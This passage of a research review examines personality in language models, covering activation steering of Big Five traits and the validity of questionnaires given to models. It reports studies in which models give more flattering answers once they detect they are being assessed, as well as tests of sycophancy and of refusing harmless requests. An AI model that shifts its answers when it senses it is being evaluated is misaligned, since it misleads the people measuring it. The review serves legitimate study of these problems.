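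All four pairs from the two-factor model have the expected signs here, unlike in most of Blas and colleagues' models. But traits from different factors, such as openness and neuroticism, are linked just as strongly. The table looks more like one axis, from a pleasant, capable and calm person to the opposite, than like two factors. Bhandari and colleagues similarly describe the changes as movement along "a broader social axis". The scoring might add to this pattern, because a judge that reads a gloomy, hostile answer may mark it down on every trait. The two teams used different directions, questions and scorers, and any of these could explain why their patterns differ.

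Directions at right angles still affect each other's traits, partly because the adjustment was small and the new directions kept 83% to 94% of the original signal. Later layers can also mix directions that are at right angles at one layer. Some side effects may be unavoidable in the text itself, since a character who becomes more outgoing will often seem friendlier too. The adjustment also reduced fluency, which was 3.8 out of 5 when steering towards extraversion with one version of the adjusted directions, compared with 4.9 in the team's earlier work.

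### Why studies disagree about independence

The same group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), reports a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the directions for extraversion and openness and −0.55 between those for agreeableness and neuroticism. Frising and Balcells found directions nearly at right angles to each other. Both results could be correct, because the two teams calculated their directions differently.

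In a hypothetical example, ten characters each have an activation made up of two numbers, the first for extraversion and the second for openness. Most of the characters are high in both traits or low in both.

| Number of characters | Extraversion | Openness | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | High | (1, 1) |
| 4 | Low | Low | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | High | Low | (1, −1) |
| 1 | Low | High | (−1, 1) |

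The five extraverted characters have an average activation of (1, 0.6) and the five introverted ones (−1, −0.6), so the mean-difference direction for extraversion is (2, 1.2). The same calculation gives (1.2, 2) for openness, and the cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.88. In a regression on the same activations, the first number predicts extraversion perfectly and the second adds nothing, so the direction for extraversion is (1, 0). The regression direction for openness is (0, 1), and the cosine similarity of these two directions is 0.

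The mean difference between extraverted and introverted characters includes differences in any other traits that tend to accompany extraversion. A regression finds the combination of numbers that best predicts extraversion, weighting each number after accounting for the others. Steering with the mean difference, (2, 1.2), would therefore raise openness as well as extraversion, unlike steering with the regression direction, (1, 0).

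But regression isn't always better for steering. Suppose instead that the first number is extraversion plus formality, the second is formality alone, and the two qualities are unrelated. To predict extraversion, a regression subtracts the second number from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). Adding this to an activation raises extraversion by 2 but also lowers formality by 1. The mean difference is (2, 0), which raises extraversion and leaves formality alone. The best direction for reading a trait may therefore be poor for changing it. This could explain why *The Steerable Self* reports reliable effects from adding mean differences but not from steering with probes.

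In Blas and colleagues' comparison of six kinds of direction, the choice of text seems to have mattered more than the choice of calculation. Mean differences from activations for whole statements gave the strongest effect in 89.5% of the open-ended comparisons. Mean differences from activations for a "Yes" or "No" answer did so in only 1.2%. Four kinds based on regression, which used the same yes-or-no activations, each did so in 2.1% or fewer.

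Random error can also make directions look independent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A ten-item scale has only 41 possible scores, so each of Frising and Balcells's regressions estimated thousands of weights from at most 41 averages. The directions can't be pure noise, since they worked on new adjectives, but noise may have hidden some of their overlap.

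Overlap between mean differences can come from the examples as well as from the model. If the first example had equal numbers of all four kinds of character, the mean differences would be (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. Any overlap that remained in a real model with balanced examples would have to come from how the model represents the traits. Hsu and colleagues' prompts with random answers were balanced in this way, and Qwen 14B Instruct's directions still resembled the human pattern.

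*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that mean differences have something in common. The researchers extracted directions for eight thinking styles from Carl Jung's theory, and separate directions for pairs of styles. They tried to rebuild each pair's direction, with its length set to 1, from the directions for single styles. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the pair's own two styles left an average remainder of 0.38. Using two unrelated styles left 0.77, whereas a random vector would leave about 1, so even unrelated styles share part of their directions. Jung's styles have much less scientific support than the Big Five, but the same method could test pairs of Big Five traits.

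### Sparse features and neurons

Some researchers have looked for smaller parts of a model that might control one trait with fewer side effects. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, Courtis and Hu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In an 8B DeepSeek model, they looked for the features that differed most between text high and low in a trait, then steered the model by strengthening the high-end features and weakening the low-end ones. They report that this increased the chosen trait while preserving the model's general performance. But they didn't measure the other traits, so we can't tell whether steering with sparse features avoids the side effects that Bhandari and colleagues found.

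Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, changed the values of neurons, the individual units that do the calculations within a layer. They showed Llama 3 8B the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked it to name the trait each one measures, which tests what the model knows about traits rather than what personality it expresses. They found neurons that responded mainly to statements about one trait. They then forced the neurons for the correct trait to very low values and those for a different trait to very high ones.

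Traits that correlate in people didn't necessarily share neurons. Agreeableness and conscientiousness shared relatively few, although both belong to the broader trait of stability. This is partly because the method selected neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others, so it tended to exclude shared ones.

Changing the neurons at layer 16 made a probe at that layer switch to the intended answer more than 80% of the time for some traits, and rarely to any other. The model's own answers were much harder to change. Altering 30% of the neurons throughout the model switched its answers as intended at most about half the time, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "neuroticism" often produced "extraversion" instead. When only layer 16 was altered, almost no answers switched as intended. The information the probe used at that layer was therefore not enough to determine the model's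 answer, and the model must have had other ways to reach it.

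## Whether human personality tests measure the same thing in models

In most experiments so far, the model answered as somebody else, such as a student, a survey participant or a fictional character. Researchers also give models questionnaires without asking them to imitate anyone, and treat the scores as the model's own. A developer might then read that one model is more agreeable than another, or less neurotic than the average person. Such comparisons make sense only if the questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people.

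### Who the respondent is

Psychologists validate a questionnaire on a large group of people before they use it to assess individuals. A single model has no obvious equivalent of that group, so researchers have assembled one in several ways. Their choice determines what the correlations between answers mean.

| One respondent is | Answers differ because of | Correlations show |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the same model | Random choices in generating text | How one model's answers fluctuate |
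| One character played by the model | The descriptions in the prompts | How the simulated people differ |
| One model out of many | Differences in training and design | How models differ |

Repeated runs of a model often produce no variation to analyse. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a questionnaire without assigning them a character, most of the answers were the same every time, even at high temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Assigning characters creates variation, but it comes from the character descriptions. If a model answers as a shy librarian and then as a loud salesman, the difference between the two extraversion scores doesn't measure how extraverted the model is.

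Researchers disagree about whether to treat a model as a population or an individual. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, treat a model as a population because validating a questionnaire requires more than one individual. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treat each model as an individual and leave out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis, since both need a sample of individuals and it is unclear how to draw one from a model.

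### The case for valid scores

The main evidence for using human personality tests on models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. They created 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short descriptions of people with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. One description is of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

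A model had to meet four criteria:

- **Reliability:** three measures, including Cronbach's alpha, had to reach at least 0.70 for each trait.
- **Convergent validity:** scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at 0.60 or more.
- **Discriminant validity:** these correlations had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.
- **Criterion validity:** each trait had to relate to the other scales at least as strongly as it does in people, and in the same direction. Agreeable respondents should be less aggressive, for example.

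The table shows the average correlations for some of the models.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Large instruction-tuned models did best, and all the base models failed. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, limits the conclusion to some models "under specific prompting configurations."

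These are good results by the usual standards for human tests, but those standards are easier for a model to meet. Every measure is a questionnaire, and the same model answers all of them with the same description in the prompt. The criterion test also accepts correlations stronger than the human ones, so the exaggeration that Liu's and Hsu's teams found would count as success. Correlations of about 0.4 between different traits are high for the Big Five, which are only weakly related in people. If one way of phrasing the instructions led a model to give more flattering answers throughout, its scores on all the traits would change together.

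A more basic problem is that the descriptions make the model answer as 50 different people, so the correlations show that it can play those people consistently, whether or not it has a personality of its own. Serapio-García and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling the result "synthetic" personality.

### Why they didn't rely on factor analysis

A Big Five questionnaire should produce five factors, with each item loading on the factor for its trait. Serapio-García and colleagues give three reasons for not requiring this. They were using existing questionnaires rather than building new ones. They had reused the same 50 descriptions with different instructions, so their respondents didn't meet factor analysis's requirement that they vary independently. Most importantly, they scored each trait as the average of its items, and they considered the factor structure unnecessary if those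 averages related to other measures as expected.

The last reason is defensible, because an average can be useful even if its parts don't measure a single thing, as a student's average grade is. But calling a score "extraversion" implies that its items measure one trait, and the label may be wrong if they don't. The repeated descriptions are also a problem for the rest of the study, because 1,250 respondents built from 50 descriptions provide much less independent evidence for any correlation than 1,250 people would.

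The team ran a factor analysis as an exploratory check. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For GPT-4o, scores based on the factors correlated with the ordinary trait scores at 0.71 on average, but at only 0.41 for extraversion. So even the best models had a recognisable but imperfect Big Five structure.

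### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues first tested whether models agreed with statements regardless of content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. They gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B without assigning them characters, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the acquiescence effect in human surveys.

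Their measure, agree bias, uses the scores after each rating of a reverse-worded item has been subtracted from 6:

agree bias = average score on forward-worded items − average score on reverse-worded items

For a consistent respondent, the two averages should be about equal, whereas someone who strongly agrees with everything has an agree bias of 4.

| Respondent | Rating of "Start conversations" | Rating of "Keep in the background" | Agree bias |
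|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent extravert | 5 | 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Always neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Always strongly agrees | 5 | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Always strongly disagrees | 1 | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

People's average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had 1.5. Agree bias equals the average raw rating of forward-worded items plus that of reverse-worded items, minus 6. A bias of 1.5 means an average rating of 3.75 across the two kinds of item, where an unbiased respondent would average 3.

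The result is clear for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose agree bias would be very unusual in a person. It is weaker for GPT-4, whose agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people but still within the normal range. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training on human feedback, if the people who rate models' replies prefer to be agreed with. A model with a high agree bias would look extraverted on a questionnaire that only asks about extraverted behaviour and introverted on one that only asks about introverted behaviour.

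### The missing five factors

In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues used a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and 100 characters, each described in a few short statements about things like hobbies and work. They also gave the questionnaire without characters, setting the model's first answer to a different option each time to create variation. None of the three models produced the clean five-factor pattern found in people. GPT-4 came closest to separating forward-worded from reverse-worded items.

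The researchers then measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers. The table shows a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable. The models played characters and saw all the items in one conversation.

| Structure tested | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for each trait, tested separately | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Three subscales for each trait | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
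| All five traits together | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

People's answers don't reach 0.95 either, so a model's failure to reach it proves little. GPT-4 matches people in the first row. The second row is more informative because the subscales describe people's answers much better than a single factor does, but describe GPT-4's much worse. The estimates for the models are also noisy because they come from only 100 characters and 60 items.

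Llama 2 had the worst fit in the first row, but its Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, higher than the 0.87 for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that a high alpha shows only that the answers to a scale's items rise and fall together, and that it doesn't indicate reliability unless the expected structure has first been shown to fit. Their argument applies to every study that cites a high alpha as evidence of a model's personality.

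The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, but its models date from 2023 and are now far behind. The researchers thought other models might simulate human variation more successfully. Newer models do simulate people better, since Zhang and Ma's digital twins often grouped Big Five items as people do, though the strength of the loadings differed. The paper's negative result about characters may therefore be out of date, but the digital twin results don't settle whether newer models give valid answers about themselves.

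### Two ideas of validity

Peereboom and colleagues looked for factors in models' repeated answers without giving the models characters to play. They gave 365 British people and three GPT models a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty. Each model answered about 400 times at different temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first HEXACO factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items from different traits. These models' answers seem to have varied more with an item's phrasing than with its content.

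GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty and entitled rage, but this isn't good evidence that it is dangerous. Its scores for honesty and humility correlated at about 0.4 with all four dark traits, whereas in people these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. Since its honesty and psychopathy scores rose together, they don't reflect either trait as we normally understand it.

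GPT-4's correlations were −0.22 to −0.24, in the expected direction. Peereboom and colleagues warn that a researcher who checked only these correlations would have concluded that the questionnaires work for GPT-4, although its answers had no sensible factor structure.

Peereboom's team partly acknowledges a limit of their own test. If a model is one individual, 400 runs are like asking one person the same questions 400 times. We wouldn't expect small changes in that person's answers to form six factors, because the factors describe differences between people. In that case, failing to find the factors doesn't tell us whether the model has traits. The team replies that honesty and the dark traits should still be related in the expected direction, but even this isn't certain, because one respondent's answers may not vary in the same pattern as answers from different respondents.

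Much of the disagreement between Peereboom and colleagues and Serapio-García and colleagues comes from what they mean by validity. For Serapio-García's team, a test is valid if its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts, much as Cronbach and Meehl proposed. Peereboom's team follows Denny Borsboom and colleagues, for whom a test is valid only if the trait exists and changes in it cause changes in the answers. In people, evidence for the first kind of validity usually supports the second, because it's hard to explain why worriers report more stress unless they differ in something like anxiety. A model could instead have learned from text which answers go together, so the same correlations are weaker evidence that it has the trait.

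### Answers that look good

People often give answers that make them look better, which is called social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in models by changing how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. A single item gives little sign that anyone is assessing the model's personality, but twenty make it obvious. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

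| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

All five scores moved in the direction that people usually consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A rise that large would put an average person's score above about 88% of people's. Shuffling or paraphrasing the items made little difference. Between one item at a time and ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

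Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that they are being evaluated. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality questionnaire more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking a Big Five survey raised its scores about as much as showing it five items did. The one-item result is the stronger evidence, because a model that sees many items might just be keeping its answers consistent with each other.

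Agree bias can't explain the shift. When the researchers reversed the wording of every item, a tendency to agree should have made the model look less extraverted and less conscientious, but its scores still moved in the desirable direction, though only by 0.54 standard deviations. Agree bias doesn't easily explain why this shift was smaller, either. If it did, the shift on the ordinary questionnaire, which mixes forward-worded and reverse-worded items, should fall between the shifts on the all-forward and all-reversed versions. Instead it was 1.22, slightly more than the 1.15 on the all-forward version. GPT-4 may have handled the negations in the reversed items differently.

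These models are old too, but the problem is general. GPT-4 scored 3.00 or 3.74 on extraversion depending on how the researcher divided up the questionnaire, and there is no good reason to call either its real score.

### Consistent answers

Defenders of these tests often point out that models answer consistently. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated tests gave stable profiles that differed from model to model, though it was harder to match a profile to the right model across languages than within one language. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than psychiatric symptoms. Neither paper settles whether the scores mean the same thing in models as in people.

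Consistent answers don't show that a test measures the same thing in models as in humans, because a bias can be as stable as a trait. Suppose several models differ only in how readily they agree. On a scale of ten forward-worded items, the model that agrees most readily always gets the highest total, and the scale looks highly reliable. If five of the items are reverse-worded and scored accordingly, a model that rates everything 4 gets the same total as one that rates everything 5. The differences between the models' totals disappear, and so does the apparent reliability.

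*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) found this pattern in 56 instruction-tuned models. The researchers calculated the proportion of each questionnaire's items for which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. This proportion almost entirely predicted how reliable the questionnaire appeared. They conclude that the profiles come from the questionnaires and aren't properties of the models. That may go slightly too far, since a stable tendency to agree is a property of a model, even if it isn't the trait named on the questionnaire.

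Questionnaires about attitudes have similar problems. Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. Most answers stayed the same when the researchers reworded an item slightly or changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt. But reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people's responses, changed many more of the models' answers, especially in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

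The scores on different tests were related as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism. However, a general reluctance to endorse offensive statements would produce the same correlation, because a strongly reluctant model would score low on both. The scores also did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks such as writing reference letters.

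### One dimension across 50 models

Many questionnaire items don't clearly apply to a language model, which has no chores and no body that could feel dizzy. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) checked how well the items of five Big Five questionnaires describe models, then gave the most suitable questionnaire to 244 models. A model can treat "I often feel dizzy" as false because it is a computer program, or answer as a typical person might. If models differ in which they do, their scores on almost any questionnaire could be affected.

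Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much newer than those in the earlier studies. Each item had its own prompt, which in the main condition didn't say who was answering.

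For each questionnaire, the researchers calculated one score that captured the main way the models' answers differed. They looked for the axes along which these 45 scores varied most. The first axis accounted for 47.1% of the variation, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. If the scores were unrelated, the first axis would typically account for only about 8% in a sample of 50 models. The first axis was also broad, as 32 of the 45 scores had correlations with it above 0.5 or below −0.5, including those for HEXACO, empathy and mindfulness.

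Models that differ on an empathy questionnaire will probably also differ in a predictable way on questionnaires about mindfulness and emotional control. The researchers call this shared axis the Pinocchio dimension. GPT-5.4-Pro was at one end and Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, was at the other. Models from the same company could be far apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

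The 47.1% describes the 45 summary scores, not the individual answers. The method keeps only the main difference within each questionnaire, which favours whatever the questionnaires have in common and discards finer distinctions. The researchers also had no human sample for the same 45 questionnaires. People's scores on tests of anxiety, self-esteem and well-being also overlap, so we can't tell from this study how much larger the shared axis is in models than in people.

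### What the dimension might mean

To interpret the axis, Plisiecki and colleagues first looked at which items went with it. Statements about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to be at the high end, but the meaning of an item's words predicted its position only weakly (R² = 0.07). The items at the extremes were mixed. The high end included both feeling overwhelmed by emotions and being friends with one's colleagues, while loneliness was at the low end.

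The researchers then used a second condition, called human simulation, in which the prompt told the model to answer as a typical person would, not as an AI. If models disagree about "I often feel dizzy" because only some of them claim to have experiences, they should disagree less when all of them describe a typical human. For each item, the researchers divided the variance of the models' answers in the main condition by the variance under human simulation. For example, if the variance falls from 1.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 4.

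The items with the highest ratios included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also persistence and appearance. The researchers averaged each model's original answers to the items with ratios above 1, giving more weight to higher ratios. The correlation between this average and the model's position on the main axis was 0.864.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures come from the same answers in the main condition. The weighted average also rises when a model agrees more with statements in general, so agreement bias could contribute to the correlation. Disagreement may also shrink on any item with a well-known typical answer, whether or not the item concerns experience. The researchers checked for a general shrinking of differences and still found that items with higher ratios had weaker links to their questionnaire's main factor under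 human simulation, but this relation was weak (about −0.2).

The best test used human judges. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, such as how much agreeing with an item attributes an inner life to the respondent and how socially desirable it is. Of these items, 289 could be compared with the axis. With all six properties in one regression, two had clear effects:

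- Models at the high end agreed more with items about inner life (standardised coefficient 0.23).
- They agreed less with socially desirable items (−0.41).

A model at the low end of the axis, such as GPT-5.4-Pro, therefore tends to reject claims about inner experience and accept flattering claims. The axis partly reflects willingness to claim human experience and partly the desirability bias that Salecha and colleagues found in older models. Desirability has the larger coefficient.

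The six properties together explained 22.1% of the differences between items in how strongly they correlated with the axis. This doesn't mean that claims of inner experience and desirability explain 22.1% of the differences between models. Some of the remaining 77.9% of the variation between items is random error, but other influences may be important. A high position on the axis describes which statements a model accepts and, as Plisiecki and colleagues stress, doesn't mean that the model has experiences.

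They suggest that the axis comes from companies training models to be agreeable while discouraging them from presenting themselves as human. The large differences between models from the same company are evidence against a deliberate policy. Testing this explanation would require giving the questionnaires to one model at several stages of its training.

### Why simulation can work when self-report doesn't

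Models can reproduce human trait structure very well, as Liu and colleagues found, even though their own scores follow a different structure. These findings come from different comparisons. The correlations in a simulation study reflect differences among the many people one model plays, while those in a self-report study reflect differences among many models that each answer once.

Suppose three models each rate the statements "I worry a lot" and "I am usually relaxed" twice, once as a worrier and once as a calm person. All three rate "I am usually relaxed" lower as the worrier, but Model A tends to give low ratings overall and Model C high ones.

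| Model | As a worrier (worry, relaxed) | As a calm person (worry, relaxed) | Average (worry, relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| B | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |
| C | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Within each model, the two items correlate at −1, as they should. A model's tendency to rate high or low shifts all its characters equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation between the items. Suppose each model instead answers with no character to play and gives its average rating. Across the three models, the same two items then correlate at +1, because the models have identical knowledge about worriers and differ only in their tendency to rate high or low.

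Real models also differ in what they know about people, but they learn from similar collections of human text and so acquire similar knowledge of human traits. Companies train them differently to answer and to talk about themselves, and there is no reason for the resulting differences to match the ways people differ. An orderly Big Five structure in a model's simulations is therefore no evidence that the Big Five describe how models differ.

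For this reason, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues for tests built for AI systems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is an early attempt. It started from 240 items and kept 100 that formed five factors. These factors include guardedness, verbosity, and responsiveness, which is a broad factor for being a good assistant. The same factors appeared when the researchers split the data in half.

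None of the five had a statistically significant correlation with a Big Five trait. But with 25 models and 25 correlations to test, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant. The largest was 0.53, so some overlap is possible. The new questionnaire was also inconsistent, since direct statements and short scenarios meant to measure the same qualities ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07).

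## Whether a model's answers about itself match its behaviour

A questionnaire score could be useful even if its items don't measure the trait they are meant to, as long as it predicts something. Psychologists say a score has criterion validity if it relates to an outcome outside the questionnaire. For example, a conscientiousness score should help predict who hands in work on time. Serapio-García and colleagues tested criterion validity in models, but the outcomes they used were the same model's answers to other questionnaires. A stricter test compares a model's answers with what it does when given a task.

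### How well people's answers predict what they do

People's answers about themselves are only a rough guide to their behaviour. In the human benchmarks used in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variation between people. Correlations between intending to do a particular thing and doing it are higher, at around 0.47, which accounts for 22%. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a range similar to the first, roughly 0 to 0.20, for correlations between self-reports and behavioural measures of broad qualities such as self-control and willingness to take risks.

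The difference between the benchmarks makes sense because a trait describes behaviour across many situations, while any single act also depends on the situation. Extraverted people talk more on average, but knowing that someone is extraverted doesn't help much in predicting whether they will speak at a particular meeting, and asking whether they intend to speak there works better.

### Broad traits and behavioural tasks

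In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, then tested their behaviour with tasks from psychology. In a card game, they told the model that some of 32 cards brought rewards and others penalties, and asked how many it would turn over. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model about a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's opposing opinion included. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

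About 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user.

This test is hard for a model to pass because the researchers compared 27 runs of each model that differed only in temperature, system prompt and random variation. They checked whether a model that described itself as slightly more careful in one run also played more carefully under the same settings. As in Peereboom and colleagues' repeated runs, a pattern found between people needn't appear within one model.

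Twenty-seven runs are also too few to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. As a rough guide, though, if the true correlation were 0.20, the measured one would have the right sign about 84% of the time. The actual proportion was only 45% to 62%, depending on the trait. The largest models did better, with 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

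### Whether human trait words are to blame

The Big Five describe how people differ. If models differ in other ways, their answers about themselves might be accurate but fit these five traits poorly. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using items about behaviours known to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

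The answers formed five factors, including deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement) and boldness (being original and opinionated). If scores on these factors also fail to predict behaviour, the use of human trait words can't fully explain the mismatch between a model's answers about itself and its behaviour.

To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model reply five times to each of 20 everyday requests, which gave 2,500 replies. 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five qualities, and three models rated all of them except those written by models from their own companies. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

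| Quality | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings explains little of the gap between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, so a good questionnaire could have reached a correlation of nearly 0.8 with them, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

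Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, which is fairly good given that its noisier ratings limited the correlation to about 0.56. With only 25 models, though, the estimate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. When Contreras analysed each request separately, the correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20 requests, which is better evidence of a real link. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (correlation 0.12), so it may reflect unrequested extras more than length.

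The average correlation of 0.09 is a little below the human benchmark of 0.20 for broad traits, even though these ratings should be easier to predict than the specific behaviours in the benchmark because they average over many replies.

The study shows that replacing human trait words isn't enough to close the gap, but it leaves open whether another questionnaire could. The five factors came from models' answers, so they capture the main ways in which models' self-descriptions differ, and their behaviour might differ in other ways. Responsiveness, for instance, may partly reflect a general tendency to give favourable self-descriptions, like the shared axis that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires.

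Scoring errors can also change the result. An earlier version of the paper reported that self-reported guardedness did match behaviour, but it hadn't reversed the items that needed reversing. The faulty guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one, and the match disappeared after the correction.

### When models do the judging

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have models judge other models' replies. In this study, the three model judges agreed reasonably well with people on every quality except deference, where they also agreed least with each other.

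For responsiveness, however, the models' self-descriptions matched the model judges' ratings much better than the human ratings (0.53 against 0.18). A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it worked. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and is one of five Contreras could have tested, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the model judges and the models they rated may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. The link remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

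The judges also relied more on length than people did. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's. Using several judges wouldn't fix a bias that all of them share.

### Stated preferences and matched choices

A questionnaire might also fail because its items and the behavioural task concern different things. Being "cautious" in general, for example, may have little to do with a card game. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced this problem by turning questionnaire items into situational judgement tests. These tests describe a realistic situation and ask what someone should do. The researchers covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness:

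1. They reworded each item as advice. An item about putting yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset with them became a recommendation that people should do this.
2. A model wrote 16 dilemmas for each of 155 statements, each with one action that follows the advice and one that goes against it.
3. Three people checked every dilemma, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three accepted.
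4. Ten people chose the better action in each dilemma.
5. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements and advised a user in each dilemma 20 times. They had to recommend one of the two actions.

In one dilemma, a flash sale for a dream trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. However, the researchers compared advice with self-report only on dilemmas where fewer than 70% of people agreed, because an obvious answer could hide a model's general tendency.

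All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the midpoint of a rating scale needn't correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. Someone can believe that people should usually think before acting and still favour quick action in many finely balanced dilemmas. Across all the dilemmas, people chose the impulsive action about 42% of the time.

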